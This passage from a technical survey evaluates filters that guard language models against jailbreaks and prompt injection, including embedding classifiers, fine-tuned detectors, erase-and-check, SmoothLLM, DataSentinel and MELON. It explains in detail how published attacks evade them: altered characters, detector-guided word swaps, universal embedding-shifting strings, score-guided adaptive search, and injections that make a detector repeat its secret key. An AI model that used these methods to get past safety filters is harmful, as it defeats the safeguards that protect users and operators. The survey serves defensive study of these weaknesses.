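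Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, most with no such clear meaning, and random forests and fine-tuned models can draw much more complicated boundaries. But training still bases these boundaries on past examples. *Defending against Jailbreak through Early Exit Generation of Large Language Models* (2024) found a similar pattern in real data. It plotted a language model's final-layer representations of 60 harmless prompts, 60 harmful ones and a set of successful jailbreaks in two dimensions. A straight line could separate the harmless prompts from the harmful ones, but the jailbreaks lay between the two groups. The jailbreaks were closer to the harmful prompts in an earlier layer, so a filter's chance of catching them depends partly on which representation it uses.

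A classifier may learn to recognize where its examples came from. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, combined 18 public datasets containing 105,000 prompts in total. Many of the datasets were entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so recognizing the source of their prompts was enough to label them correctly. The classifiers took a language model's internal activations as input rather than text embeddings, but they were also simple models trained on labelled prompts. When every dataset was represented in training, logistic regression had an AUC of 0.996. When Fomin left each dataset out of training in turn and tested on it, the AUC fell to 0.912. A separate classifier could identify which dataset a prompt came from with up to 96.6% accuracy.

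Shire and Kim found similar problems with fine-tuned detectors. One of their detectors caught nearly all attacks in most subject areas but only 43.5% of those involving code. They also tried to reduce false positives by training on harmless prompts that resemble attacks. This nearly eliminated false positives on test prompts of the same kind, but many remained on security-related prompts from public collections. Nobody was trying to evade the filter in any of these tests, whereas an attacker who knows the training data can look for the gaps.

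### When the filter and the model read text differently

A filter can also fail because it processes a prompt differently from the model it protects. The two often have different tokenizers, so they can split the same text into different tokens. They are also trained on different data, and the filter may accept less text at a time. A small filter may fail to recognize a request written with altered spelling or unusual symbols, and approve it even though the larger model can still interpret it.

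In *Bypassing Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Detection in LLM Guardrails*, Hackett, Birch and colleagues (2025) tested this problem separately from reworded attacks. They changed 476 prompt injections and 78 jailbreaks in two ways. Twelve methods altered the characters in ways fixed in advance. Eight programs used feedback from the detector and replaced the words that most affected its verdict with near-synonyms or misspellings. The table shows the average share of prompt injections that passed five of the six detectors, and omits the sixth because it is only for jailbreaks.

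| Detector | Unaltered | Altered characters | Changed words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's Azure Prompt Shield | 41% | 72% | 63% |
| Protect AI, version 1 | 62% | 77% | 95% |
| Protect AI, version 2 | 16% | 20% | 68% |
| Meta's Prompt Guard | 0.2% | 70% | 3% |
| Vijil Prompt Injection | 1% | 88% | 15% |

As the first column shows, some detectors missed many attacks that nobody had altered. Most of the 77% of altered attacks that passed Protect AI's first version would probably have passed unaltered. Prompt Guard, by contrast, caught almost every unaltered attack and almost every one with changed words, but missed 70% of those with altered characters. Missing unaltered attacks and being fooled by alterations are therefore at least partly separate weaknesses.

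These rates measure how often prompts passed the filter, not how often attacks succeeded, and altering a prompt can make it less effective. Hackett and colleagues checked whether the altered prompts still worked, but acknowledge that their effectiveness needs to be measured more rigorously.

Developers can reduce the mismatch by converting unusual characters to a standard form and giving the converted text to both the filter and the model. This would not help against attacks that change words, and it could damage legitimate text that uses those characters.

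### Embedding classifiers under direct attack

The table omits NVIDIA's NeMo Guard, which uses Galinkin and Sablotny's random forest. Hackett and colleagues tested this detector, so their results are direct evidence about an embedding classifier. NeMo Guard missed 13% of the unaltered jailbreaks, 73% of those with altered characters and 65% of those with changed words. The 65% was the highest miss rate for changed words among the five detectors they tested on jailbreaks. It is more relevant here than the 73% because the word changes were adapted to the detector.

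Liang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking LLMs' Safeguard with Universal Magic Words for Text Embedding Models*, tested logistic regression and two other simple classifiers that read fixed embeddings. They attacked the embedding model instead of the classifiers, after noticing that its embeddings cluster around a common direction. Adding certain short pieces of text to any prompt shifts its embedding along that direction or away from where it started. The classifier then receives an embedding unlike those it was trained on. With these additions, the AUC of all three classifiers fell close to 0.5, the level of random guessing.

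An attacker doesn't always need to know which embedding model a filter uses. Liang and colleagues also used other embedding models to find additions to prompts, then tested them on filters that used a larger model. The AUC of one filter, a support vector machine, fell from 0.87 on unaltered prompts to between 0.43 and 0.54 with these additions. The AUC of the other two classifiers fell less, and in one case hardly at all.

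The researchers also propose a repair that subtracts the average embedding from every embedding and rescales the result. This largely restored the classifiers' performance and slightly improved it on unaltered prompts. But they ran only a static test, using additions they had found before making the repair. An attacker who knew about the repair could search for new additions.

Ayub and Majumdar's classifiers have not been directly tested in this way, so their robustness can only be judged by analogy. The analogy is fairly close, since these classifiers also combine fixed embeddings with logistic regression, a random forest or a similar method. But the success rates above depend on the embedding model, training data and threshold, so they can't be assumed to apply to Ayub and Majumdar's classifiers.

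### Adaptive attacks on fine-tuned detectors

Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, tested eight defenses for AI agents that read outside material. Three were detectors, and the others changed the prompt or retrained the agent's model. The attacker had full access to the agent and the defense, the highest of the four levels of knowledge. The researchers adapted the attack to each defense and ran 100 test cases on two agents, one built on Vicuna-7B and the other on Llama 3 8B. The adapted attacks succeeded more than 50% of the time against every defense tested on each agent.

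One of the three detectors was a fine-tuned model from Protect AI. It caught 61% of the original injections, but only 1% of the adapted attacks on the first agent and 10% of those on the second. The attacker had also optimized the adapted attacks to make the agent follow the injected instructions, which raised their overall success rates. Without any defense, the original injections succeeded only 9% of the time against the Llama agent, while the adapted attacks succeeded far more often even with a defense in place.

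Zhan and colleagues tested each defense separately. Their attack on the fine-tuned detector was a version of GCG, so a perplexity filter might have caught many of its strings. They list the lack of tests on combined defenses as a limitation.

Nasr and colleagues found attacks that don't have this weakness. Their twelve defenses comprised three that add to the model's prompt, three that train the model on attacks, four filters and two that rely on a secret. They used four families of attack:

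- gradient-based methods, which calculate from a model's internals how to change the text
- reinforcement learning, which trains an attacking model through trial and error
- search, in which a language model repeatedly rewrites the most promising attempts
- people, who competed for prizes to find successful attacks

The researchers tested each defense only with the attacks they thought most likely to work. Against the filters, they used a search and human attackers. The search could make up to 800 attempts at each of 80 scenarios in which an agent used tools such as e-mail and calendars. After each attempt, it received the detector's verdict and confidence score. The table shows the results of the search when the agent ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The static attack was a standard template from the benchmark.

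| Filter | User tasks completed | Static attack success | Adaptive attack success | Median attempts to first success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 30 |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 21 |
| Model Armor (Google) | 59% | 28% | 90% | 22 |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 46 |

Only PIGuard stopped the static attack completely in this test, although most of the original evaluations reported near-zero attack success rates. PromptGuard and Model Armor hardly reduced the attack's success rate. PIGuard also did best against the adaptive search, but the agent completed only about half as many user tasks with it as without a filter. The median numbers of attempts understate the work involved because they include only scenarios where the attack eventually succeeded. Even so, a typical success took fewer than 50 attempts, which a program can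 make quickly.

Results also depended on the model behind the filter. With OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini, the search succeeded 75% of the time without a filter and 49% of the time with PIGuard, but PromptGuard made no difference. Nasr and colleagues expect a larger budget would raise these rates.

Many of the successful attacks looked like routine office instructions and gave no obvious sign of trying to override the user. A filter that sees only the text can't easily tell such an instruction from a real one, because the difference is who wrote it and what the user wanted. Flagging all such text would block a lot of ordinary business correspondence. The researchers also report that their attacks got past several detectors used together.

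### How much the confidence score helps

These attacks may have worked only because the attacker could see the detector's confidence score. An attacker who sees that a change has lowered the score from 0.98 to 0.90 can keep that change and try another, but without the score, every blocked attempt looks equally bad. Nasr and colleagues don't report the same search without the scores, so their results can't show how much the scores contributed.

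The assumption is realistic for three of the four filters. Anyone can download Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard and PIGuard and calculate their scores privately. A company that uses one of them gains little by hiding its scores unless it also hides which filter it uses. Model Armor is proprietary, so the assumption favors the attacker more in its case.

Hackett and colleagues offer some evidence about attacks on classifiers that don't reveal their scores. Azure Prompt Shield returns only a verdict, yet 63% of the prompt injections with changed words got past it, compared with 41% of the unaltered ones. The researchers then used scores from the second version of Protect AI's classifier, which is public, to choose which words to change before sending the prompts to Azure. This raised the success rate on prompt injections by 1 to 10 percentage points for seven of the eight programs and lowered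 it slightly for the eighth. On jailbreaks, no program got more than three additional prompts out of 78 past Azure.

Hiding the score therefore seems to make attacks less efficient, but it doesn't prevent them. An attacker can recover some of the lost information from a similar public filter. In the human competition run by Nasr and colleagues, participants who didn't know whether any defense was present also got past Protect AI's detector and PromptGuard.

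### The case for using them anyway

One defense of these filters is that they take little compute to run and that most attackers are not experts. Nasr and colleagues accept this, describing detectors as easy to deploy and useful against some unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks, though limited. Wang and colleagues point out that a filter that runs before the main model also saves the compute needed to answer the prompts it blocks.

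The evidence supports this reply for some filters. The random forest caught about 96% of the jailbreaks in JailbreakHub while flagging few harmless prompts, and people who copy jailbreaks from internet forums would use similar prompts. PIGuard reduced the static template's success rate from 30% to zero, but it also greatly reduced performance on ordinary tasks. The evidence is weaker for PromptGuard and Model Armor, which let through most of the static attacks that succeeded without a filter. The protection also fades as new jailbreaks spread, until developers retrain the filter.

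The second version of Protect AI's detector let fewer prompt injections through than the first. Hackett and colleagues began disclosing their findings to vendors in February 2024, and Protect AI released the new version that April. According to Ayub and Majumdar, the update changed both the training procedure and the data. The share of prompt injections that passed fell from 77% to 20% with altered characters, and from 95% to 68% with changed words. Hackett and colleagues don't say that the disclosure led to the update, and they describe no fixes by the other vendors. Nasr and colleagues also tested the second version and reported an attack success rate of 90%.

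## Filters with a mathematical guarantee

The trained classifiers did well in their developers' tests but failed against attacks those tests did not include. Some researchers have therefore tried to prove that a defense works against every attack of a stated kind, including ones nobody has invented yet. They call such a guarantee a certificate.

A certificate satisfies Kerckhoffs's principle for the kind of attack it specifies. The proof covers every possible attack of that kind, so it holds even if the attacker has studied the filter's code and weights. It does not cover other attacks. Two early certificates, for erase-and-check and SmoothLLM, date from 2023, when GCG's gibberish suffixes were a major concern. Both apply to text that an attacker adds to a harmful request.

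### Erase-and-check

Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, start with an ordinary safety filter that labels a text as harmful or safe. Erase-and-check runs it repeatedly on the same prompt:

1. Run the filter on the whole prompt.
2. Delete the last token and run the filter on the remainder.
3. Continue until d tokens are gone, where d is a limit that the developer chooses.
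4. Block the prompt if the filter flagged any version.

Suppose d is 10 and an attacker adds six tokens to a harmful request. After six deletions, the filter reads the bare request. The theorem states this in general. For a harmful request P and any suffix S of at most d tokens,

Pr(erase-and-check blocks P + S) ≥ Pr(the filter flags P).

The proof works because P itself is always one of the versions checked. The suffix may fool the filter on all the other versions, but the filter rejects the input if it flags even one version.

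Developers can therefore calculate the guarantee by testing the filter on undisguised harmful requests, without running any attacks. In tests by Kumar and colleagues, Llama 2, a general-purpose model from Meta, flagged 92% of 520 requests from a public collection. DistilBERT, a much smaller model that they fine-tuned for the task, flagged all 120 of its test requests. These rates hold for every suffix up to the limit. This is a large improvement for DistilBERT, because when it was used alone, a version of GCG cut its detection rate to zero by adding 12 tokens.

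The method also extends to tokens added elsewhere in a prompt, but the number of versions to check grows quickly. The table shows the count for a 100-token prompt.

| Where the attacker adds tokens | Most tokens added | Shortened versions to check |
|---|---|---|
| At the end | 20 | 20 |
| In one block anywhere | 20 | 1,810 |
| Scattered anywhere | 6 | About 1.27 billion |

### What the erase-and-check guarantee leaves open

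Erase-and-check's guarantee doesn't depend on secrecy. An attacker who knows d and has the filter's weights still can't find a suffix of up to d tokens that hides a harmful request that the filter would flag without the suffix. But the attacker also knows where the guarantee ends, and can add more than d tokens or change the request itself. Kumar and colleagues leave changes inside the harmful request to future work.

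The filter's accuracy on bare requests is less certain than the theorem. The 92% is an average over a fixed list, and an attacker can choose a request from the 8% that the filter misses. A filter that misses none of 120 requests could still have a true miss rate of about 2.5% on requests from the same collection. Results on other collections could be much worse, as they were for Galinkin and Sablotny's embedding classifier.

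### SmoothLLM

*SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) relies on the observation that GCG suffixes are fragile. GCG succeeded 98% of the time against Vicuna, an open model. Changing 10% of the characters in each suffix reduced this to below 1% for some kinds of random change.

SmoothLLM makes N copies of the prompt and randomly alters a fixed percentage of the characters in each. The model answers every copy, and a separate judge labels each answer as harmful or not. SmoothLLM returns one of the harmful answers if more than half are harmful, and one of the others if not. It relies on changing the prompt, but it is not strictly an input filter because it also takes a vote on the model's answers.

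Write α for the chance that altering one copy breaks the attack. Ties count as successful defenses, so at least half of the copies must break it. The chance of a successful defense is then

protection = Σ C(N, t) × αᵗ × (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, where t runs from N/2 (rounded up) to N,

and C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N. With 10 copies, five are enough.

| Chance α of breaking the attack in one copy | Protection with 10 copies | Protection with 20 copies |
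|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| 0.5 | 62.3% | 58.8% |
| 0.2 | 3.3% | 0.3% |

The vote only helps if α is high enough. When α is 0.2, a single altered copy would stop the attack 20% of the time, but a vote over ten copies would stop it only 3.3% of the time, and adding more copies lowers that rate further.

To calculate α, Robey and colleagues assume that a suffix is "k-unstable", meaning that the attack fails exactly when at least k of the suffix's characters change. Suppose the prompt has m characters, the suffix has s of them, and SmoothLLM replaces M characters at random positions. Ignoring the small chance that a replacement matches the original character,

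α = Σ C(s, i) × C(m − s, M − i) / C(m, M), where i runs from k to the smaller of M and s.

The GCG prompts for Llama 2 averaged 168 characters, including a 96-character suffix. Altering 10% of such a prompt changes 16 characters, about nine of them in the suffix. If breaking the attack takes eight changes to the suffix, α is about 0.8 and ten copies stop the attack more than 99% of the time. If it takes eleven, α is about 0.22 and the success rate of the defense drops to about 5%.

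### Who decides how fragile an attack is

SmoothLLM draws new random changes for every prompt, so an attacker who has read the code can't predict them. This randomness meets Carlini and colleagues' conditions for a legitimate secret. But while erase-and-check's theorem limits only the length and position of the added text, SmoothLLM's also assumes that the attack fails once k of its characters are changed. The value of k depends on the attack, so an informed attacker has good reason to look for one that survives more changes.

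Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested the fragility assumption and found no sharp cut-off, even for GCG. On Llama 2, when they replaced k separate characters, the attack's success rate roughly followed

success rate = 0.292 × e^(−0.376k) + 0.013.

It fell quickly at first, then levelled off at about 1.3%. The success rate of PAIR, the attack in which another model rewrites the request in fluent language, generally fell more slowly and levelled off higher. This is consistent with Robey and colleagues' own results on Vicuna, where SmoothLLM cut GCG's success rate from 58% to 1% on a standard set of requests, but PAIR's only from 82% to 47%.

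Kumarappan and Mehrotra propose a weaker assumption, that an attack succeeds with probability at most ε after k or more changes to the suffix. This gives

α ≥ (1 − ε) × Pr(at least k suffix characters change).

A developer estimates k and ε from tests of known attacks. In the paper's example, with k = 6 and ε = 0.05, ten copies are enough for 95% protection against GCG-style attacks on Llama 2. These numbers are more realistic, but they apply only to attacks that behave like the ones tested, and the paper assumes that attackers don't adapt to the defense. The certificate therefore loses much of its usefulness once the defense is disclosed.

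Robey and colleagues tested an adaptive version of GCG and found it no stronger than the ordinary one. They also point out that GCG can't attack SmoothLLM directly, because GCG needs gradients and SmoothLLM's random vote doesn't provide any. These findings are weak evidence about other attacks, because the search that Nasr and colleagues used against trained filters needed only feedback on each attempt, not gradients.

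### Computing cost and harmless prompts

SmoothLLM with ten copies runs the full model ten times for every prompt, but this can take much less than ten times as long. On Vicuna, the time per prompt rose from about 3.7 seconds with two copies to 4.2 with ten, probably because the hardware processed the copies together.

Robey and colleagues argue that the attacker has to do most of the computation, since GCG needs about 256,000 model queries to produce one suffix. However, the defender also has to process harmless prompts. If one prompt in 10,000 is an attack, running ten copies of each prompt takes 100,000 model runs per attack, which is the same order of magnitude as the attacker's queries. An attacker who reuses a suffix needs even fewer queries per attack.

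The altered characters also make ordinary questions harder to answer. Robey and colleagues measured this on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning on which guessing would score 50%. When they used ten copies and replaced 5% of the characters at scattered positions, Llama 2's score fell from 76.7% to 62.1%, losing more than half of its advantage over guessing. The score fell only to 70.3% when they replaced one continuous stretch of text and used 20 copies.

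They report that a variant avoids most of this loss by answering the original prompt whenever the vote finds no attack. But if altering the copies disabled an attack, the vote would find none, and the variant as they describe it would then answer the original prompt with the attack intact. That is hard to reconcile with the low attack success rates they report, and their theorem doesn't cover the variant.

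Erase-and-check runs faster when it uses a small filter and only has to handle suffixes. With DistilBERT, it took 0.3 seconds per prompt to guard against one inserted block of up to 30 tokens, compared with 0.02 seconds for a single check. Guarding against six scattered tokens took 28 seconds, even though the test prompts averaged only about 14 tokens.

Each extra check increases the chance of flagging a harmless prompt by mistake. For suffixes, the Llama 2 version passed about 97% of harmless prompts and the DistilBERT version about 98%. The pass rates would probably be lower in practice, because ChatGPT wrote the harmless test prompts and the published examples are general-knowledge questions, unlike the security questions that caused problems for Shire and Kim's detectors.

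Kumar and colleagues also offer faster versions without a guarantee. One checks a random 30% of the shortened prompts. It caught more than 90% of GCG attacks in under 0.03 seconds each. They aimed those attacks at the underlying classifier rather than the complete defense, so the test was not fully adaptive.

### When the whole prompt is the attack

For their August 2026 audit, Pratap and colleagues collected 100 fluent jailbreaks that don't depend on a removable suffix. The table shows how often these jailbreaks succeeded. It includes the perplexity filter, which never flagged anything, for comparison.

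| Model | No defense | SmoothLLM | Erase-and-check | Perplexity filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 4.1 | 56% | 49% | 43% | 52% |
| Phi-4 | 24% | 38% | 20% | 11% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0% | 4% | 11% | 1.2% |
| Gemma 4 | 0% | 0% | 4% | 5% |
| OLMo 3.1 | 0% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Qwen 3.6 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Mean | 13.33% | 15.17% | 13.16% | 11.53% |

Neither certified defense made much difference on average. Erase-and-check's mean was 13.16% whether it deleted 10%, 30% or 50% (about 198 tokens) of the prompt.

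Both theorems remain true, but neither offers useful protection here. SmoothLLM's theorem assumes that changing a limited number of characters will break the attack. A role-play scenario with some misspelled words is still the same scenario, so k is larger than the number of characters SmoothLLM alters, and α in the formula is zero. In practice the model will still refuse some copies, but only because it would often have refused anyway, so the vote mostly repeats the model's usual behavior.

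Erase-and-check's theorem requires a harmful request that the filter can recognize once the suffix is removed. If the harmful meaning is spread throughout the prompt, deleting the end may leave a shorter prompt that the filter still can't recognize as harmful. The theorem still applies with a suffix of zero tokens, but then it guarantees only that erase-and-check will detect the original jailbreak at least as well as the filter alone.

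The rise on Phi-4 from 24% to 38% suggests that SmoothLLM can make a model less safe, but it may be mostly variation between runs. Phi-4's rate also fell by 13 points behind a perplexity filter that never flagged a prompt. The rise has a p-value of about 0.03, without any correction for the 30 combinations of model and defense in the audit. Pratap and colleagues suggest that random typos leave the meaning intact but disturb the wording that the model learned to refuse, which is plausible but which they haven't tested.

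The audit's version of erase-and-check may also differ from the published one. The published method either blocks a prompt or passes it on unchanged, so it can't have caused the rise from 0% to 11% on DeepSeek-R1. Pratap and colleagues also count 91 missed jailbreaks among prompts whose shortened versions were all unsafe. If "unsafe" was the filter's verdict, the published method would have blocked all of them. The audit is therefore better evidence that these prompts fall outside the theorems than of exactly how well the two defenses perform.

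### Certificates for changes that keep the meaning

A guarantee against rewording would be more useful than one against added suffixes, but it is harder to prove. Erase-and-check can list every place where a suffix might begin, and SmoothLLM can calculate how many of its changes will probably land in the suffix. A paraphrase can alter every word, so there is no separate suffix and neither guarantee applies.

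Ji, Hou and colleagues, in *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing*, replace SmoothLLM's random typos with rewrites that keep the meaning, such as paraphrases and summaries, but they make no formal guarantee. In the audit, attacks succeeded 16.00% of the time against this defense, slightly more often than with no defense. A faithful rewrite of these jailbreaks would probably preserve the attack. Pratap and colleagues calculate that seven safe verdicts out of seven would show, with high confidence, that most such rewrites of a prompt are safe. But that would apply only to rewrites the system generates, and an attacker can write a different prompt.

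*Guarding the Meaning* (2025) trains safety classifiers to give the same score to different phrasings of a model's response. One language model writes the paraphrases and another checks that the meaning is unchanged. The method measures and encourages consistency but doesn't guarantee it for paraphrases outside the test.

*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes "Certified Semantic Smoothing", a method that makes copies of the prompt, hides random parts of each, and takes a vote. Despite the name, the certificate covers changes to a limited number of tokens, not paraphrases in general. At the recommended setting, each copy keeps 70% of the tokens an attacker can alter, and the paper reports certificates covering 14.6 altered tokens on average.

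That figure can't be right. A single altered token would appear in about 70% of the copies and, in the worst case, change the verdict on all of those copies, which is enough to swing the vote. The condition that Cheng and colleagues derive in their proof rules out certifying even one altered token at this setting. They state a weaker condition in their theorem, but it doesn't follow from the proof.

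Wang, Jin and colleagues designed the certificate in *CluCERT* for small changes that preserve meaning, such as replacing words with synonyms. Some earlier certificates for text classifiers also covered synonyms, using a fixed list of allowed replacements. Covering synonyms comes closer to the problem of rewording, but the guarantee assumes that the attacker keeps most of the original sentence. Turning a request into a role-play or spreading it over several messages changes the text much more.

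## Filters that depend on a hidden prompt or random key

The certificates described above need no secret, but they cover only narrow kinds of attack. Other researchers publish how their filter works but keep one part secret, such as a random string or a hidden instruction. If that part serves as a cryptographic key, the filter can meet Kerckhoffs's principle.

A secret protects a filter from attackers who know how it works only if the secret is hard to guess, the operator replaces it for each request, and an attack can't succeed without it. The last condition is easy to overlook because a good cipher meets it automatically: nobody can read the message without the key. But a language model processes everything in its prompt, so an attacker's text can influence it even if the attacker doesn't know the secret.

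### How much a random key can protect

A random key of k bits has 2ᵏ equally likely values, so a single guess is right with probability 2⁻ᵏ. Suppose a right guess always defeats the filter, and write q for the chance that an attack succeeds without the key. The attacker's chance on each attempt is then

P = 2⁻ᵏ + (1 − 2⁻ᵏ) × q.

The table shows P for three key sizes, each taken from a scheme described below.

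| Possible keys | q = 0 | q = 5% | q = 38% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 84 | 1.2% | 6.1% | 38.7% |
| 8 billion (seven random letters) | 1 in 8 billion | 5.0% | 38.0% |
| 8 × 10²⁸ (96 bits) | 1 in 8 × 10²⁸ | 5.0% | 38.0% |

If every attack needs the key, seven random letters already give good protection. If some attacks work without it, making the key longer soon stops helping, because the filter's safety is limited by the chance that an attack succeeds without the key. An attacker who knows the design can also try to raise that chance.

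### Known-answer detection and DataSentinel

Known-answer detection finds injected instructions by exploiting a model's tendency to follow them. Before an assistant reads an outside document, the filter tells a separate language model, the detector, to repeat a secret string and ignore the text that follows, which is the document. If the detector repeats the string, the filter passes the document. Otherwise, the filter blocks it, because the detector has probably followed instructions in the document instead.

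*Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses* (2023) reports that this was the most effective of the detection methods it compared. But the method missed injections that did not override the instruction to repeat the string.

Liu, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *DataSentinel*, tried to reduce such misses by making the detector easier to hijack. They trained it in a simulated game against an attacker. Write L(key) for a loss that is small when the detector repeats the secret string, and L(task) for one that is small when the assistant carries out the injected task. Leaving out the averages over examples, the game is

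min over detectors { max over attacks [ −L(key, attack) − α × L(task, attack) ] + β × L(key, harmless text) }.

The simulated attacker looks for text that makes both of its losses small, so that the detector repeats the string and the assistant still obeys the injection. The trainer then adjusts the detector so that it fails to repeat the string on those attacks but still repeats it on harmless text. The numbers α and β balance these goals. Liu and colleagues alternated the two steps for three rounds, using GCG for the attacker's search. Training took about three hours on one graphics processor and cost roughly 90 cents.

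Their threat model closely follows Kerckhoffs's principle, since the attacker knows the detector's weights and the wording of its instruction and lacks only the string. DataSentinel wrongly flagged at most 1% of harmless texts and missed at most 7% of attacks from earlier research. Liu and colleagues also tested three attacks adapted to the filter. The miss rate for these was up to 6%, except when the assistant's real task was sentiment analysis (judging whether a text is positive or negative). When both the real and injected tasks were sentiment analysis, the miss rate reached 87%. The attacker can then change the assistant's answer without changing its task, so there may be no competing instruction for the detector to follow.

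### Why DataSentinel failed with its key still secret

The secret string in DataSentinel has seven letters, so an attacker has about one chance in 8 billion of guessing it. In *How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM*, Choudhary, Anshumaan and colleagues (2025) accept that guessing is hopeless but argue that the attacker doesn't need to know the string, because it is in the same prompt as the attacker's text. Language models don't keep instructions separate, so an injected instruction can refer to the rest of the prompt, contrary to what known-answer detection assumes. A detector can therefore obey the injection and still output the string.

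They divide the miss rate into two parts:

miss rate = ε₁ + ε₂.

Here ε₁ is the chance that the detector ignores the injection and repeats the string as instructed. For an attack adapted to the filter, ε₂ is the chance that the detector follows the injection and so outputs the string. DataSentinel's training lowers ε₁ by making the detector more likely to follow injections, but this also raises ε₂. A detector that followed every injection would have an ε₁ of zero and would miss every adapted attack.

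Choudhary and colleagues tested this on the published DataSentinel detector with 500 different random strings. The detector revealed the string 94.8% of the time, so replacing the string for each request would not have helped. They then compared the detector with its base model, Mistral-7B, on seven kinds of injected task.

| | Mistral-7B before training | DataSentinel |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless texts flagged | 79–100% | 0–1% |
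| Standard attacks missed | 0.8–8.5% | 0% |
| Adapted attacks missed | 4.5–11.7% | 46.5–98.7% |

Choudhary and colleagues conclude that the training did not improve robustness and left the detector much worse against adapted attacks. Their comparison with the untrained model is weaker evidence against the training than it seems, because the untrained model flagged nearly everything, harmless or not, and so missed few attacks. Even so, DataSentinel missed at least 87% of the adapted attacks on six of the seven injected tasks. It did best on summarization, the task used in its training, but still missed almost half.

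The attacker in these tests knew the wording of the detector's instruction, so an operator might try hiding that too. Choudhary and colleagues expect this to fail, though they don't test it. They argue that the detector's instruction has a fixed answer, while the answer to the assistant's real task depends on the document, and that an attacker can exploit this difference without knowing the exact wording.

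Nasr and colleagues found a second way past DataSentinel. They used reinforcement learning to write text that switched the assistant between sentiment analysis and spam detection. The attack got past the filter in every case, and the assistant performed the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as with no defense. The successful text redefined the assistant's task by calling spam detection the main task and sentiment analysis a secondary signal for it. It did not openly tell the model to abandon its instructions. A detector whose only job is to repeat a secret string probably treats such text as more material to ignore. It repeats the string correctly, so the filter passes the attack even though the string stays secret.

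Liu and colleagues had already reported this weakness for matching tasks, and this result extends it to a case where the two tasks differ. However, the attacking model was scored during training partly on how likely the detector was to output the secret key, so the key helped the search even though the published attack text doesn't contain it. Choudhary and colleagues' attack had no such help, so it is better evidence that an attacker doesn't need the key.

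### MELON and what secrecy was worth

Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *MELON*, hide a task instead of a string. Their filter checks an AI agent's tool calls, such as sending an e-mail or making a payment, in three steps:

1. The agent works on the user's request and proposes its next tool call.
2. The same model runs again on the documents and tool results collected so far, but with a neutral dummy task, such as summarizing them, in place of the user's request.
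3. The filter compares the proposed call with every call from the dummy runs. If two are similar enough, it stops the agent.

A summary requires no tool calls, so if the model tries to send an e-mail during the dummy run, the instruction must have come from the documents. A matching call in the real run suggests that the agent has been hijacked. MELON reduced the average success rate of four fixed attacks on OpenAI's GPT-4o from 16.06% to 0.24%. It also roughly doubled the number of model calls, and the agent completed 68% of ordinary tasks, down from 80%. MELON stopped nine of 97 harmless tasks. Zhu and colleagues note that in all nine the user had asked the agent to carry out instructions from an outside source, which they consider a real risk.

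Nasr and colleagues attacked MELON both with and without knowledge of how it works, so their results roughly show how much secrecy protected it. The table shows the attacks' success rates against an agent running on Meta's Llama-3.3-70B.

| Attack | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Fixed template, with MELON | 23% |
| Automated search without explicit knowledge of MELON | 76% |
| Automated search with the paper and implementation | 95% |
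| Automated search, no defense | 100% |

MELON stopped 24% of the attacks when the attacker was uninformed and 5% after full disclosure, so secrecy accounted for about four-fifths of the little protection it gave against this search. When the informed search succeeded, it typically needed 13 attempts, compared with 14 when there was no defense. Disclosure raised the attack success rate by 19 percentage points, while switching from a fixed template to an uninformed search raised it by 53. The uninformed search found, by chance, attacks that triggered tool calls in the real run but not in the dummy run.

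The 19-point gap comes from one defense on one base model. Nasr and colleagues also tested MELON on three other models, where the search succeeded 71% to 89% of the time, but they don't report separate success rates for the uninformed search on those models. The test set had 80 scenarios. Treating the two searches as independent samples gives a 95% confidence interval of about 8 to 30 points for the gap. The researchers also mention high variance between runs of the search.

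The gap also doesn't measure the value of the dummy task as a key, because the informed attacker learned not only the dummy task but also that a second run takes place and how the filter compares the calls. A test that follows Kerckhoffs's principle would give the attacker the whole design and have the operator draw a new dummy task for each request. Zhu and colleagues tried four other dummy prompts, including translation and grammar checking, and the success rate of a fixed attack stayed between 0.95% and 1.43%. An operator could therefore rotate dummy tasks with little loss of protection against fixed attacks. Rotation probably wouldn't stop an informed attacker, though, because MELON relies on an injection having the same effect whatever task the model is doing. An injection that takes effect only during the user's real task breaks that assumption, and writing one requires anticipating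 the real task but not the dummy task.

The paper also offers a mathematical guarantee for a version with n dummy tasks. The filter averages the similarity scores from n dummy runs and compares the average with a threshold. If the expected similarity for attacks is above the threshold by a margin m, the chance of missing one is at most

e^(−2nm²).

With 100 dummy tasks and a margin of 0.2, that is about 0.03%. But the formula assumes that the attack's expected similarity is above the threshold, and an informed attacker would lower it. If it falls below the threshold, averaging over more dummy runs makes the filter more likely to miss the attack, much as extra copies hurt SmoothLLM when each copy rarely breaks the attack.

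Participants in the human competition didn't know whether a defense was present. One challenge used the same task with and without MELON. With MELON, the share of successful submissions fell from 11.1% to 0.4% on one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro. The effect was much smaller on OpenAI's GPT-5, and at one of its two settings the share rose slightly. These shares count every submission, including those from inexperienced participants, so they can't be compared with the search's success rates. Participants still produced 69 successful attacks on MELON. Both people and the search attempted 29 scenarios, which covered several defenses. At least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. No group in the competition was told about the defense, so we don't know how the same people would have done after reading the paper.

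### Delimiters, spotlighting and randomized templates

Some developers put the secret in the main prompt. They mark where untrusted text begins and ends and tell the model not to follow instructions between the marks. These schemes depend on a secret in the same way, but they aren't strictly filters because they don't block anything.

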